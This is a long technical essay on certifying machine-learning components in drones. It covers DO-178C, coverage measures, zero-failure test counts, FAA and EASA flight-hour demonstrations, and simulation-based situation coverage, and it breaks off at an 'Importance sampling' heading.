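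One proposal is to treat the trained network as the low-level requirement. Programmers can then show that the code on the aircraft carries out the network's arithmetic correctly. This is worth doing, but it doesn't establish whether the network detects people. DO-178C doesn't require evidence of that at Level D, where it has no objectives for low-level requirements and only nine of its 43 verification objectives apply. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a network can meet every Level D objective, provided that it doesn't go on learning in flight. But Level D is for software whose failure has minor effects, so it doesn't suit software that could guide a drone onto a pedestrian.

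If a neural network's weights stay fixed after training, engineers can normally build it to give the same output for the same image every time. The network is then deterministic, so they can repeat a test, but they still lack a reason to expect the right output for a slightly different image. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that traceability assumes deterministic software. Its further claim that neural networks don't satisfy this assumption is misleading for networks with fixed weights.

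Sarathy, Baruah and colleagues, in *Realizing the Promise of Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, cite an older and more relevant list of problems, from a 2019 report by the Forum for Aeronautical Software on applying DO-178C to machine learning. The report identifies four difficulties: writing testable requirements, dealing with unanticipated inputs, separating the software's contribution from the data's, and showing with acceptable confidence that the outputs stay within safe bounds. The last is close to the York claim, which came five years later.

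### Structural coverage

DO-178C also requires developers to measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Statement coverage is the share of statements that run at least once. Decision coverage also requires each decision to come out both true and false. The strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. In hand-written software, a gap in coverage may reveal a missing test or code that isn't based on any requirement.

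These measures reveal very little about a neural network. Its code mostly multiplies and adds numbers in the same order for every image, and it uses the weights to distinguish a person from a bush. *DeepXplore* (2017), which introduced a program that searches for errors in neural networks, reports that ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run every line of code in each of 15 networks. A network with random weights would achieve the same coverage, because the code doesn't change.

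The researchers proposed neuron coverage instead, the share of a network's internal units that respond strongly to at least one test input. The same ten inputs gave neuron coverage of 0.3% to 33.1%, so high coverage is at least harder to reach by this measure. But high neuron coverage doesn't show that a network is reliable either. The full test set reached 100% neuron coverage on the networks that detect malicious PDF files. Starting from 2,000 files in that set, DeepXplore still found between 789 and 1,253 inputs per network on which the networks disagreed, so at least one was wrong each time. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) cites later work in which testers who aimed for neuron coverage found fewer inputs that caused failures.

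### Using two networks to reach Level C

At Level C, traceability and coverage can no longer be left out. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, attempted this level with a system that reads airport signs in camera images, for example to warn pilots who are about to cross a holding line without permission. They used two networks with different designs, built by different people in different programming languages and trained on images from different flight simulators. A monitor passes on the first network's answer only if the second network reports the same sign in roughly the same place.

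The researchers examined 23 objectives that Level C adds. They report that they met 14 directly and covered another four by testing the networks rather than the final code. They used the two-network design to justify the remaining five, which include traceability to high-level requirements and structural coverage. EASA's guidance on machine learning at the time had no counterparts for these.

They also created a form of traceability for the data by tagging every image with the requirements it serves. A reviewer can then see that one dataset has 48 images in snow and 96 in fog. This helps reviewers find gaps in the data, but it can't show that the network has learned to read signs in snow.

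The case for the five objectives depends on the two networks rarely making the same mistake. If each errs on 1% of signs, both err on 1 sign in 10,000 when their errors are independent, but on 1 in 100 when they always err on the same signs, and then the monitor may not detect the errors. Using different designs and data is a sensible way to reduce shared errors, but the researchers don't report how often both networks were wrong together. They set the monitor's threshold so that the system would answer more than 95% of the time, and did not derive it from a tolerable failure rate.

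### Whether ordinary software is any different

A serious objection is that if a missing failure probability in the fault tree disqualifies a neural network, it should disqualify an autopilot as well. DO-178C doesn't produce a failure probability for ordinary software either. It defines assurance as planned and systematic actions that provide "adequate confidence and evidence" that a product or process satisfies its requirements. A software level determines how rigorous those actions must be and has no failure rate attached to it. Regulators nevertheless accept hand-written flight software for passenger aircraft on this kind of evidence.

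The objection is right that a parts list gives no failure rate for a neural network, but it gives none for hand-written software either. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures come from design mistakes present from the start. Engineers can estimate a failure rate by running the software on inputs that represent its real use. Dong and colleagues describe this as established practice for conventional software. It is also possible for a network, although very low rates take an impractical number of tests. The York claim requires a specified confidence and reliability from AI, which a regulator who relies on DO-178C doesn't require from ordinary code.

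But reviews, traceability and coverage give engineers a reason to generalise from a limited number of tests of ordinary code, and that reason is missing for a network. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, explain that traditional software safety relies on checking a program against an explicit specification of its behaviour. They ask what anyone could verify the system against when training data take the place of that specification. This matters most for inputs that nobody has tested. A reviewer who reads the comparison with 10 degrees can infer how the software will treat an untested slope of 37 degrees. A successful test on one photograph of a person with an umbrella gives no such assurance about the next photograph.

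This reply has a weakness, because an explicit requirement can be wrong. One older landing method that Guerin and colleagues review looks for parts of the image with few edges. Engineers could trace every line of such a program to a requirement and test every branch. A calm canal or an empty traffic lane can also have few edges, so the program could meet its requirement and still land the drone in the water. Following DO-178C can show that code does what its requirements specify, but only observation can show whether areas with few edges are free of people.

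Only part of the gap is specific to AI. DO-178C does not give ordinary software a failure rate either, and ordinary software can also fail when nothing is broken. A safe place to land is hard to specify for any kind of software, although in practice the difficulty arises mostly with learned software, because hand-written rules do the task so poorly. The part specific to AI is that engineers cannot read a learned program and work out how it will treat an untested case. This matters greatly for a network that has to find people, because almost every image in a real emergency will be an untested case. Careful development can still prevent mislabelled data and programming errors, but p has to be estimated mainly by counting how often the network fails in representative trials.

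## Counting the tests needed

Suppose that a landing-site network fails on each demand with probability p, and that the result of one demand has no bearing on the next. It then passes n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a long run of passes is unlikely, so a tester who sees such a run can rule out high values of p. At confidence C, the run supports the claim that the failure probability is at most p when

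(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Solving for n gives the number of demands that the network has to pass without a failure:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

A network that fails on 1 in 500 demands has a 5.004% chance of passing 1,496 in a row and a 4.994% chance of passing 1,497. The campaign therefore needs 1,497 demands without a failure to support a limit of 1 in 500 with 95% confidence. When the limit is small, dividing 3 by it gives nearly the same answer.

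| Limit on failures | No failures, 95% confidence | No failures, 99% confidence | One failure allowed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| 1 in 500 | 1,497 | 2,301 | 2,371 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 14,978 | 23,024 | 23,718 |

For the suburb, a limit of 1 in 500 is a tenfold reduction, and 1 in 5,000 is a hundredfold reduction. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires about 50% more tests, whereas a limit ten times lower requires ten times as many.

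Even 100 landings without a strike would not be enough to show that a network makes landing over the suburb safer. An unguided landing there strikes someone one time in 50, so it takes 149 landings without a strike to show with 95% confidence that the network does better.

Counting near misses can shorten a test campaign. In the fault tree, the network meets the limit of 1 strike in 500 if it guides the drone to within two metres of a person on at most 1 landing in 140. Showing this takes 418 landings with no touchdown that close to a person, instead of 1,497 landings without a strike. The saving depends on the other figures in the tree.

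### What one failure does

If the campaign allows one failure, the tester has to add the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − C

Allowing one failure raises the number of landings needed by about 58%, from 1,497 to 2,371 for a failure rate limit of 1 in 500. If the tester planned for 1,497 landings and one of them fails, the results support a limit of only about 1 in 316.

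The tester has to choose how many failures to allow before the first landing takes place. A tester who stops at 1,497 landings if there are no failures, but continues to 2,371 after a failure and still claims the original limit, gives a bad network two chances to pass. A network that fails on exactly 1 in 500 demands would pass 7.6% of the time, so the confidence is about 92%.

Allowing one failure is often worth the extra tests, because even a good network can fail during testing. A network with a true failure rate of 1 in 5,000, a tenth of the 1 in 500 limit, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 1,497 landings, and so of being rejected if no failures are allowed. With 2,371 landings and one failure allowed, its chance of being rejected drops to about 8%.

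Developers will usually want to repair the network after a failure, and the old test count then no longer applies to the software they intend to fly. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make a program. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure. Retraining a neural network can change every weight, so the safest course is to restart the count from zero.

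### Rates per hour

For a function that works throughout the flight, engineers state the limit as a rate per hour, λ. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the chance of flying T hours without one is exp(−λT), and the tester needs

T ≥ −ln(1 − C) ÷ λ

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per million flight hours takes about 3 million flight hours without a failure. For a limit of one per billion, it takes about 3 billion. A thousand drones that each fly ten hours a day would finish the first test in 300 days and the second in about 820 years.

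Two papers from 1993 made this the standard argument against proving very low failure rates by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail in one of a billion ten-hour missions. They calculate that testers would expect to wait more than a million years for a single failure with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

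Butler and Finelli also examine two ways around the problem. The first is to find and repair faults, watch the failure rate fall and extrapolate. Using data from six programs, they fitted a line to the falling rates to estimate when each program would reach the target. One would reach it after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold.

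The second way is to run several independently written programs and let them vote. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, two will fail together about once in ten billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the engineers would believe the system was a thousand times more reliable than it was. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million test inputs, in which far more errors coincided than would be expected if the failures were independent. Engineers therefore need to measure joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

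Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar limit by a different kind of statistics. In a Bayesian analysis, the tester starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For a tester who starts with no relevant knowledge, the probability of surviving a further t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. The tester can be 95% sure only that it will run for about another 53 hours. To believe that the software will more likely than not run for a billion hours without failing, the tester first has to observe it running that long without a failure.

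A tester with good reasons for confidence could start from a stronger belief, but it is hard to find reasons that are strong enough. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who tests for 1,000 hours without failure and wants an even chance of a million more failure-free hours must have believed almost as much before testing. A good development record provides only modest support. If all n earlier products of a method met their target, and the tester knew nothing else, the probability that the next one will meet its target is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has about an 8% chance of missing its target.

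Extremely reliable software does exist, as Littlewood and Strigini accept. They mention American telephone exchanges that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in 1990. But the operators learned this from a great many exchanges in use, after the decision to rely on them, and the argument concerns what anyone can show before such a decision.

Later writing has done little to overturn this conclusion. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, again concludes that the reliability one can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing when validating software at its strictest level, yet acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high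 reliability.

Testing may still be feasible for ordinary levels of reliability. Butler and Finelli apply their argument to rates below one failure in ten million hours, and one of the two solutions they name is to require less reliability. Many drone targets allow far higher failure rates.

### Why a rare demand helps

Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that rarely receive input. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to show that it meets its target. Testing for the same target would take over a million years if the system received ten inputs a second. They set this exception aside because flight control software works continuously. They also warn that checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it.

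An emergency landing function, however, is rarely used. Suppose, as before, that emergencies over the suburb arise once in 10,000 flight hours and that every strike kills. To stay within one death per million hours, the drone may strike someone in at most 1 in 100 emergencies. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 299 test landings without a strike. The operator also has to show that emergencies are no more frequent than assumed, which takes about 30,000 flight hours without an emergency at the same confidence. The combined claim then has at least 90% confidence. Testing the death rate directly at that level would take about 2.3 million flight hours without a death.

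Detect and avoid benefits less from this, because the software has to search the sky on every flight and can raise a false alarm at any moment. Its missed detections can be counted per encounter, but its false alarms have to be measured as a rate per hour.

### Flight-hour demonstrations in the United States

Drone regulators already accept flight hours as evidence. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses durability and reliability testing to approve the design of drones it considers low-risk. These drones fly no higher than 400 feet and stay away from open-air crowds, and one pilot may supervise up to 20 of them.

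The Federal Register's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) sets out the terms for Wing's Hummingbird, a delivery drone of about 15 pounds. The manufacturer must fly it across its whole range of speeds, weights, winds and temperatures, including the worst combinations, on routes that resemble its intended work. Once an aircraft has begun the tests, the manufacturer must report all its flights. The tests must finish without a loss of control, a collision, a departure from the permitted area or an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area. After a failure, the FAA decides how many hours to add based on how much redesign is needed, and may reset the count to zero.

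ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020) also requires at least three aircraft, with hardware and software that stay the same throughout. This makes it reasonable to add their flight hours together, but the manufacturer can't retrain a network during the program.

The criteria for the Hummingbird don't specify a number of hours or a confidence level. The FAA and each applicant agree on the hours in a separate document, the means of compliance, based on the reliability the applicant proposes to meet. A pilots' union asked for a fixed failure rate, such as one per billion flight hours. The FAA answered that its approach keeps the aircraft safe without a fixed rate.

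ASSURE's *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022) followed several manufacturers through the certification process for 23 months. During that time, the FAA also changed the basis for the hours from population density to a "reliability category", which disrupted the manufacturers' budgets and test plans. The FAA had first estimated 90 days for the whole process, but after two and a half years, ASSURE knew of only a few companies that had reached the flight tests.

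An outsider needs to know the agreed hours to tell how reliable an approved drone has proved to be. Dividing the failure-free hours by three gives the mean time between failures that they support at 95% confidence. For example, 3,000 hours without a failure support a limit of one failure per 1,000 hours.

### The test-based route in Europe

In Europe, a designer of drones for SAIL III operations normally declares that the design meets a set of published requirements. EASA's *Means of compliance for the design of UAS operated in SAIL III* mentions a "functional test-based method" as an alternative, but it gives no test hours or confidence level for this method and refers applicants to their national authority. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA finalises means of compliance for SAIL III* reports that designers need a design verification report for SAIL IV, and that EASA has published a table of ways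 to meet each requirement.

The loss-of-control rates that EASA associates with each SAIL show how many failure-free hours a purely statistical demonstration would need. An authority could ask for fewer hours if it also had other evidence.

| Level | Tolerable losses of control | Failure-free hours at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SAIL III | about 1 per 1,000 hours | about 3,000 |
| SAIL IV | 1 per 10,000 hours | about 30,000 |
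| SAIL V | 1 per 100,000 hours | about 300,000 |
| SAIL VI | 1 per million hours | about 3 million |

A manufacturer with a dozen drones could fly 3,000 hours in a few months. Amazon's 1,070 test hours with the MK30 are too few for even the first row. If no drone had lost control in that time, the hours would support an upper limit of about one loss of control per 357 hours.

### Whether the hours contain any demands

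These hours, like Amazon's test flights, may never trigger the emergency landing function. At one emergency per 10,000 flight hours, a 3,000-hour campaign has about a one in four chance of including even one emergency. Collecting 1,497 emergencies in normal flight would take about 15 million hours.

The American rules make the problem worse. The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, asked the FAA not to count it as a failure if a drone notices a fault and lands early in a safer place. The FAA refused. It accepted that such a system may make flying safer, but said these hours are meant to measure the reliability of the whole aircraft, so any landing outside the agreed recovery area counts as a failure. The rule is sensible for measuring how often emergencies happen, but it means a drone can pass only if its emergency landing network never had to pick a site outside that area, so a successful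 campaign includes no real demands on the network.

A separate set of tests comes closer, because testers can create demands by deliberately causing failures. The manufacturer has to show that probable failures, such as a lost motor, radio link or satellite signal, don't make the drone leave its permitted area or go out of control. But a drone can meet both conditions and still descend, under control, onto a crowded pavement.

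The FAA tried to address this in its proposal for the Hummingbird, which required tests to show that a landing "always stays well clear of all people and other obstacles". Wing and three industry groups objected that no practical amount of testing could show this. The FAA replied that "always" merely emphasised the kind of result it would accept, and left the details to the means of compliance. The objectors were right about the statistics, since no finite number of landings can establish "always". Tests could have checked a limit such as 1 failure in 500 landings.

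Detect and avoid is tested only if the manufacturer requests approval for it. Even then, ordinary flight hours may contain few useful encounters. An encounter tests the avoidance manoeuvre only if it would otherwise have ended in a near collision, and most aircraft that come into view would have missed the drone anyway.

Testers therefore have to stage the demands. For a landing-site network, they could fly over a district closed to the public, with mannequins in place of people, and cut the power available to the drone without warning. If each landing takes ten minutes, including the climb back to height, one team could complete 1,497 landings in about 250 hours, or six working weeks, and 14,978 landings in about 2,500 hours.

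### A thousand frames are not a thousand tests

All these counts assume independent demands. Successive pictures from a camera are almost identical, so a miss in one tends to recur in the next, as with the person in deep shadow. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 1,000 in under two minutes, but they don't count as 1,000 independent tests, and replaying a recording adds no further tests.

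Survey statisticians have a rough formula for such clusters. If each flight supplies m pictures, and the results within a flight have a correlation of ρ, the pictures from one flight are worth about

m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tests. With 1,000 pictures and a correlation of 0.5, that is two tests. With a correlation of only 0.01, it is 91. A campaign without failures can't be used to estimate ρ, because every result is the same. It is safer to count each landing as a single test, which also matches the claim.

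Whole landings can be clustered too. Suppose that a network always fails in districts with pale gravel paths, which make up 1% of the suburb, and never fails elsewhere, so its true failure rate is 1 in 100. A team chooses ten districts at random and makes 150 landings in each. There is a 90% chance that none of the ten has pale gravel paths, in which case the team records 1,500 successes and claims with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 500. But landings in the same district all succeed or all fail together, so the team has carried out only ten independent tests for this kind of failure.

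The same doubt applies to the 100 trials per set-up that de la Torre-Vanegas and colleagues ran, because many of the simulated landings took place in the same few recorded scenes.

To satisfy the independence condition, a tester would draw each demand separately from the conditions in which the drone will fly, with a new place, time of day, light, and arrangement of people and traffic each time. Littlewood and Strigini say that a reliability figure applies to a program only in a particular environment, and that they know of no way to convert it into a figure for another. The staged landings over a closed district do not meet the independence condition, because six weeks in one place in June may produce 1,497 landings but only a few independent tests of light and weather.

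### Targets that testing can reach

Testing alone can show a failure rate of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, even if every landing needs a new location. A small company could manage the 299 landings needed to show 1 in 100. Over the crowded market, where 1 in 5 unguided landings strikes someone, that rate would already be a twentyfold reduction. Showing the tenfold reduction for the suburb takes 1,497 landings, which is expensive but possible for a manufacturer that can get access to enough different places.

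A large company could conceivably make the nearly 15,000 flights needed to show a rate of 1 in 5,000, but it probably couldn't find that many separate places and conditions. Showing a hundredfold reduction over farmland, to 1 in 100,000, would take about 300,000 landings. At ten minutes each, these would take one team about 25 years, and the manufacturer would want to replace the network long before the end. A manufacturer can't demonstrate a rate of one failure per million hours or less for any continuously working function on a new drone, unless a large fleet is already flying it.

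The York claim is therefore too broad. For a modest limit, a fixed network and a narrow operational design domain, testers can use a century-old statistical method to demonstrate a specified reliability with a specified confidence, provided that the staged emergencies resemble real ones. The claim holds for testing alone once the limit falls to around 1 in 5,000, but hand-written software would face the same obstacle.

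## Choosing test situations and using simulation

The 1,497 staged landings would show a tenfold reduction in danger over the suburb only if they varied as much as real emergencies do. A manufacturer can't produce low sun, dust or a crowded pavement on demand for a test flight, but it can simulate all of them without endangering anyone. It then has to decide which situations to simulate, how to turn the results into a failure probability, and whether the simulator is realistic enough for that figure to apply to a real drone.

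### From a domain model to a grid of situations

In *Situation coverage*, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) propose judging a test campaign by the range of situations it includes. They imagine a delivery robot that leaves the road to avoid a pile-up and skids towards a group of children because nobody had planned for snow. If the software distinguishes only dry, wet and icy weather, testers may try all three and never notice that it doesn't handle snow. Tests based on written requirements would also miss the problem if no requirement covered snow.

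To measure situation coverage, testers list the factors that might matter, divide each into a few values, and work out the share of all combinations of values that they have tested at least once. In an example about a self-driving car, Alexander and colleagues distinguish 15 shapes of road junction and four kinds of road user. Testing each shape and each kind of road user separately gives 19 items to cover. Testing every kind of road user at every shape of junction gives 60, and has a better chance of revealing, say, that the car doesn't allow for how far a lorry swings out as it turns.

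The grid depends on what Alexander and colleagues call a uniformity hypothesis, the assumption that the system behaves the same way throughout a cell, or at least fails in the same way. This is often untrue. For example, the car might collide with the lorry only when the two arrive from particular directions, and the grid has no factor for direction. They admit that a tester could cover all 60 cells without running a case that exposes the fault. They suggest several varied runs per cell and advise against relying on coverage alone.

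Testers also have to decide when a run counts as covering a situation. They can count it as soon as the simulated map contains a lorry and a crossroads, or only once the car has met a lorry at a crossroads. The second rule is harder to program but gives much better evidence.

For a drone, the factors can come from a domain model, which is a structured description of the conditions in which the drone will work. The York model of an underground mine includes airflow, dust, light, methane, machinery, people and the materials of the walls, floor and roof, which together give thousands of combinations. Every added factor multiplies the number of combinations, so fifteen factors with two values each give 32,768. Testers need fewer runs if they require only that every pair of values from different factors occur together in some run. With five two-valued factors, six well-chosen runs are enough for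 that, compared with 32 for every combination. However, these runs may miss a failure that needs three conditions at once.

A good grid could prevent errors like the one with the pale gravel paths, because the team would have to test over every ground surface listed in the grid, but only if someone thinks to include gravel.

### SCALOFT

The York group applied this idea to its mine drone in SCALOFT, which runs on a simulator called ALOFT. *Aloft* (Imrie, Howard and colleagues, 2024) describes how the simulator reproduces the laser-scanned mock mines and a PX4 Vision quadcopter, whose depth camera records an image and the distance to what it shows. The drone steers around obstacles with PX4-Avoidance, the program Khatiri and colleagues tested, which has no neural network. The learned component is YOLO, a widely used object detector that others had trained on a general collection of photographs.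 When YOLO detects a person, the controller lowers the drone's top speed for the rest of the flight, because the person may still be nearby but out of sight. A bump sensor records collisions only for the testers.

In the SCALOFT tests, the drone starts in an open area, enters the mine, turns a corner, surveys close to a wall and returns. Proma and colleagues vary five factors:

| Factor | One value | Other value |
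|---|---|---|
| Route | no corner to turn | at least one corner |
| Obstacle in the path | no | yes |
| Waypoints | all in open space | at least one near a wall |
| Light | overhead lamp | total darkness |
| Person | present | absent |

Five factors with two values each give 2⁵, or 32, situations. The program picks one at random, marks it as covered and simulates the flight, while a monitor checks two safety requirements. The drone must avoid collisions in all conditions. When it detects a person within a specified distance, it must also slow down and avoid hitting them. Read literally, the second requirement doesn't apply to a drone that never detects the person, although missing a person is the most dangerous error a detector can make. The researchers did count a late detection as a violation.

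With the lamp on and nothing in the way, the drone completed its mission. In total darkness, it followed its route for a short distance and turned a corner, but then hit a bar inside the mine. The collision shows that the tests can expose a dangerous condition even when no one has deliberately introduced a fault. It doesn't show much about AI, because PX4-Avoidance does the steering. A real drone might also do better, since many depth cameras project their own infrared light and can measure distances in the dark.

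To check that SCALOFT would notice a faulty drone, the researchers planted three faults, which they derived from HAZOP guidewords:

| Guideword | Planted fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late | The drone detects a person 3 seconds late | It fails to slow down |
| Unintended | A false collision warning every 20 seconds | It hits a wall |
| More | A larger threshold for reaching its goal | It goes off course and hits something before the next waypoint |

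SCALOFT detected a safety violation in all three cases. This is a useful check on the monitor, but three faults are very few. Even if they were a random sample of all plausible faults, a method that detects three out of three could still miss up to 63% of such faults, at 95% confidence. The late-detection fault was also easy to detect, because a delay of 3 seconds uses up all the time the controller had to stop the drone in the group's 2024 test scenario.

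The grid is also small. It omits dust, which is in the domain model, and treats light as either on or off, so it leaves out the dim conditions in which a detector may work only some of the time. SCALOFT marks a cell as covered before the flight, so the cell counts even if the drone crashes before reaching the waypoint. Random selection also wastes runs on repeated cells. After 32 random picks, about 12 of the 32 cells would still be untested, and covering them all would take about 130 runs on average. Proma and colleagues don't report what percentage they covered. They also assume that the individual components have already been tested sufficiently, so the study doesn't test the detector's reliability, which is what the York claim is about.

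Proma (2025), in *Making Autonomous Drones Safer Through Situation Coverage based Safety Testing*, planned to replace the simple percentage with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. She hoped it would show how evenly the tests were spread over the grid. As of August 2025, the group had not implemented or assessed it.

### Concentrating on risky situations

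The group turned to choosing test situations by risk in *Fuzzifying the Operational Design Domain* (Proma, Bin Firoz and Paterson, 2026). The paper uses fuzzy logic, in which a tunnel can be partly "narrow" and partly "medium" rather than strictly one or the other. Expert rules, for example that narrow tunnels are more dangerous in poor light, turn the degree to which each label applies into a risk score. Many situations that would be high-risk under sharp boundaries become medium-risk, which leaves fewer to test first.

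In *Targeting the Right Situations*, Proma (2026) then tested whether the scores help testers find faults. She made five faulty versions of the flight control software by changing, for example, an arithmetic operator or a condition. Each version flew ten simulated runs in situations chosen at random and ten in situations with a risk score above 0.7. The faults were exposed in 12 of the 50 random runs (24%) and 48 of the 50 high-risk runs (96%). One version, which combined two kinds of fault, passed all ten random runs and failed all ten high-risk ones.

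This is a large difference, but Proma reports no runs of the unmodified software in the same high-risk situations. In the earlier SCALOFT tests, the drone crashed in the dark without any planted fault. If the unmodified software also fails in dark, narrow tunnels, some of the 48 detections may be due to the tunnel rather than the planted fault. The planted faults were in ordinary control code, so the experiment doesn't show whether high-risk situations expose errors in the person detector.

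Risky situations are useful for finding faults, but their riskiness also makes them unrepresentative of the average flight, so the 96% figure is also not an estimate of how often any drone fails in use.

### Why coverage is not confidence

Suppose that a drone passes one run in each of the 32 SCALOFT situations, so coverage is 100%. If the situations are equally common in use and each run is representative of its cell, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of about 9% on the failure probability at 95% confidence. This is far above the 1 in 100 or 1 in 500 of the suburb example.

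If the situations are not equally common, the result is much weaker. Suppose half of all demands fall in a single cell. A drone that fails 95% of the time in that cell, and never elsewhere, still has a 5% chance of passing all 32 runs. Its overall failure probability is 47.5%, so passing all 32 runs, even with every cell covered, can only rule out overall failure probabilities above 47.5%.

After a single clean run in a cell, the upper limit on its failure probability is still 95%. Lowering that limit to 1 in 100 takes 299 clean runs per cell, or 9,568 for all 32. If every cell's failure probability is below 1 in 100, the overall rate is too, however often each situation occurs. A simulator can easily complete 9,568 runs, but a grid with fifteen two-valued factors would need almost 10 million. The runs within each cell must also be representative.

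In aviation, even high coverage is difficult to reach. Under EASA's guidance on machine learning, test data should cover the whole operational design domain with the necessary completeness and representativeness, but the guidance doesn't specify how to measure either. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, tried to make completeness measurable for VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system that tells an aircraft to climb or descend. Dividing its five inputs into small intervals gives about 55 million combinations. The researchers reduced this to 192,000 by leaving out the system's previous advice and fixing the other aircraft in level flight.

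They then removed combinations that they judged could not lead to a collision. An aircraft that can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute can reach another aircraft's height within τ seconds, to within the 100 feet that count as a near collision, only if their difference in height is at most

100 + (3,200 ÷ 60) · τ feet

With ten seconds left, differences greater than about 633 feet need no test. The researchers also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, leaving 76,416 combinations. Their existing simulations had produced 1.97 million rows of data but covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.62%. The researchers had not designed the simulations for coverage, but the method lists the missing combinations, which they can simulate next.

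Stefani and colleagues maintain that the reduction discards nothing relevant to safety, which is debatable for aircraft that are moving apart. If the system wrongly tells a descending aircraft to climb back towards another one, it can cause a near collision, and the reduced grid doesn't require a test of that decision. They do accept that coverage is necessary but not sufficient, since a ticked cell means that a test took place there, not that the system behaved correctly.

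### Weighting by real exposure

To get an overall failure probability from simulated runs, testers can weight the failure rate in each situation by its share of real demands, much as Dong and colleagues did with the cells of their toy problem:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here pᵢ is the failure rate in situation i, and wᵢ is its share of demands, or exposure. Suppose a team simulates 1,000 emergency landings in each of three conditions over the suburb. A failure is a touchdown within two metres of a person, which the fault tree allows on at most 1 landing in 140. With invented figures:

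| Condition | Share of emergencies | Failures in 1,000 landings | Contribution to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 1 | 0.0009 |
| Low sun | 9% | 10 | 0.0009 |
| Dust | 1% | 100 | 0.0010 |

The total is 0.0028, or about 1 in 360, which is well within the limit. Counting failures without weighting them would give a much higher rate, 111 in 3,000 or 1 in 27, because dust makes up a third of the tests but only a hundredth of the emergencies. The weighted figure is still an estimate, not an upper bound. Most of its statistical uncertainty comes from the clear days, where the team saw only one failure. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate on those days could be almost five times the observed rate.

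The estimate also depends on the weights. If dust is present in 10% of emergencies instead of 1%, and clear days make up 81%, the total rises to about 1 in 85 and the network no longer meets the limit. A team that takes its weights from weather records could easily underestimate the weight for dust, because the records show how often the air is dusty, not how often it is dusty when a drone has to land. The second figure is higher if dust helps cause emergencies. Alexander and colleagues recommend a wide margin for such estimates. They suggest that a tester with a target of one in a million might ignore a situation only if its estimated probability is below one in a hundred million.

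The Kullback-Leibler divergence can show whether a set of tests matches the expected exposure:

D = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

P(x) is the share of situation x in real use and Q(x) is its share in the tests. D is zero if the two match everywhere. Suppose that 90% of emergencies happen in daylight and 10% at dusk, but the team splits its tests evenly. Then D is 0.9 · ln 1.8 + 0.1 · ln 0.2, or about 0.37. If the team instead uses the measure to check how evenly its tests are spread, as the York group planned, the same tests score zero. An even spread is a good way to look for faults, but it matches real use only if all situations are equally common.

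Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, calculated this divergence for two neural networks that avoid other aircraft, one by climbing or descending and the other by turning. They propose treating values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as a failure, though no regulator has set these thresholds.

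| Input | Intervals covered | Divergence | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to closest approach (vertical system) | 100% | 0.0002 | Excellent |
| Difference in height (vertical system) | 89.65% | 1.04 | Fail |
| Direction of the other aircraft (horizontal system) | 99.41% | 1.12 | Fail |

The difference in height failed because the data were concentrated within about 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution extended to 2,800 feet on either side. So the tests covered nearly every interval, but in the wrong proportions. The result also depends on how the difference between distributions is measured. The same height data rate as good by Cramér's V.

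A more basic limitation is where the target distributions come from. Stefani and colleagues recommend deriving them from real flight data where possible, but their demonstration used expert assumptions, such as a uniform distribution for the direction of the other aircraft. A low divergence then shows that the tests match those assumptions, which may differ from real traffic. The researchers also compare one input at a time, so a campaign could include the right share of dusk flights and the right share of crowded streets but never a crowded street at dusk.

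### Importance sampling

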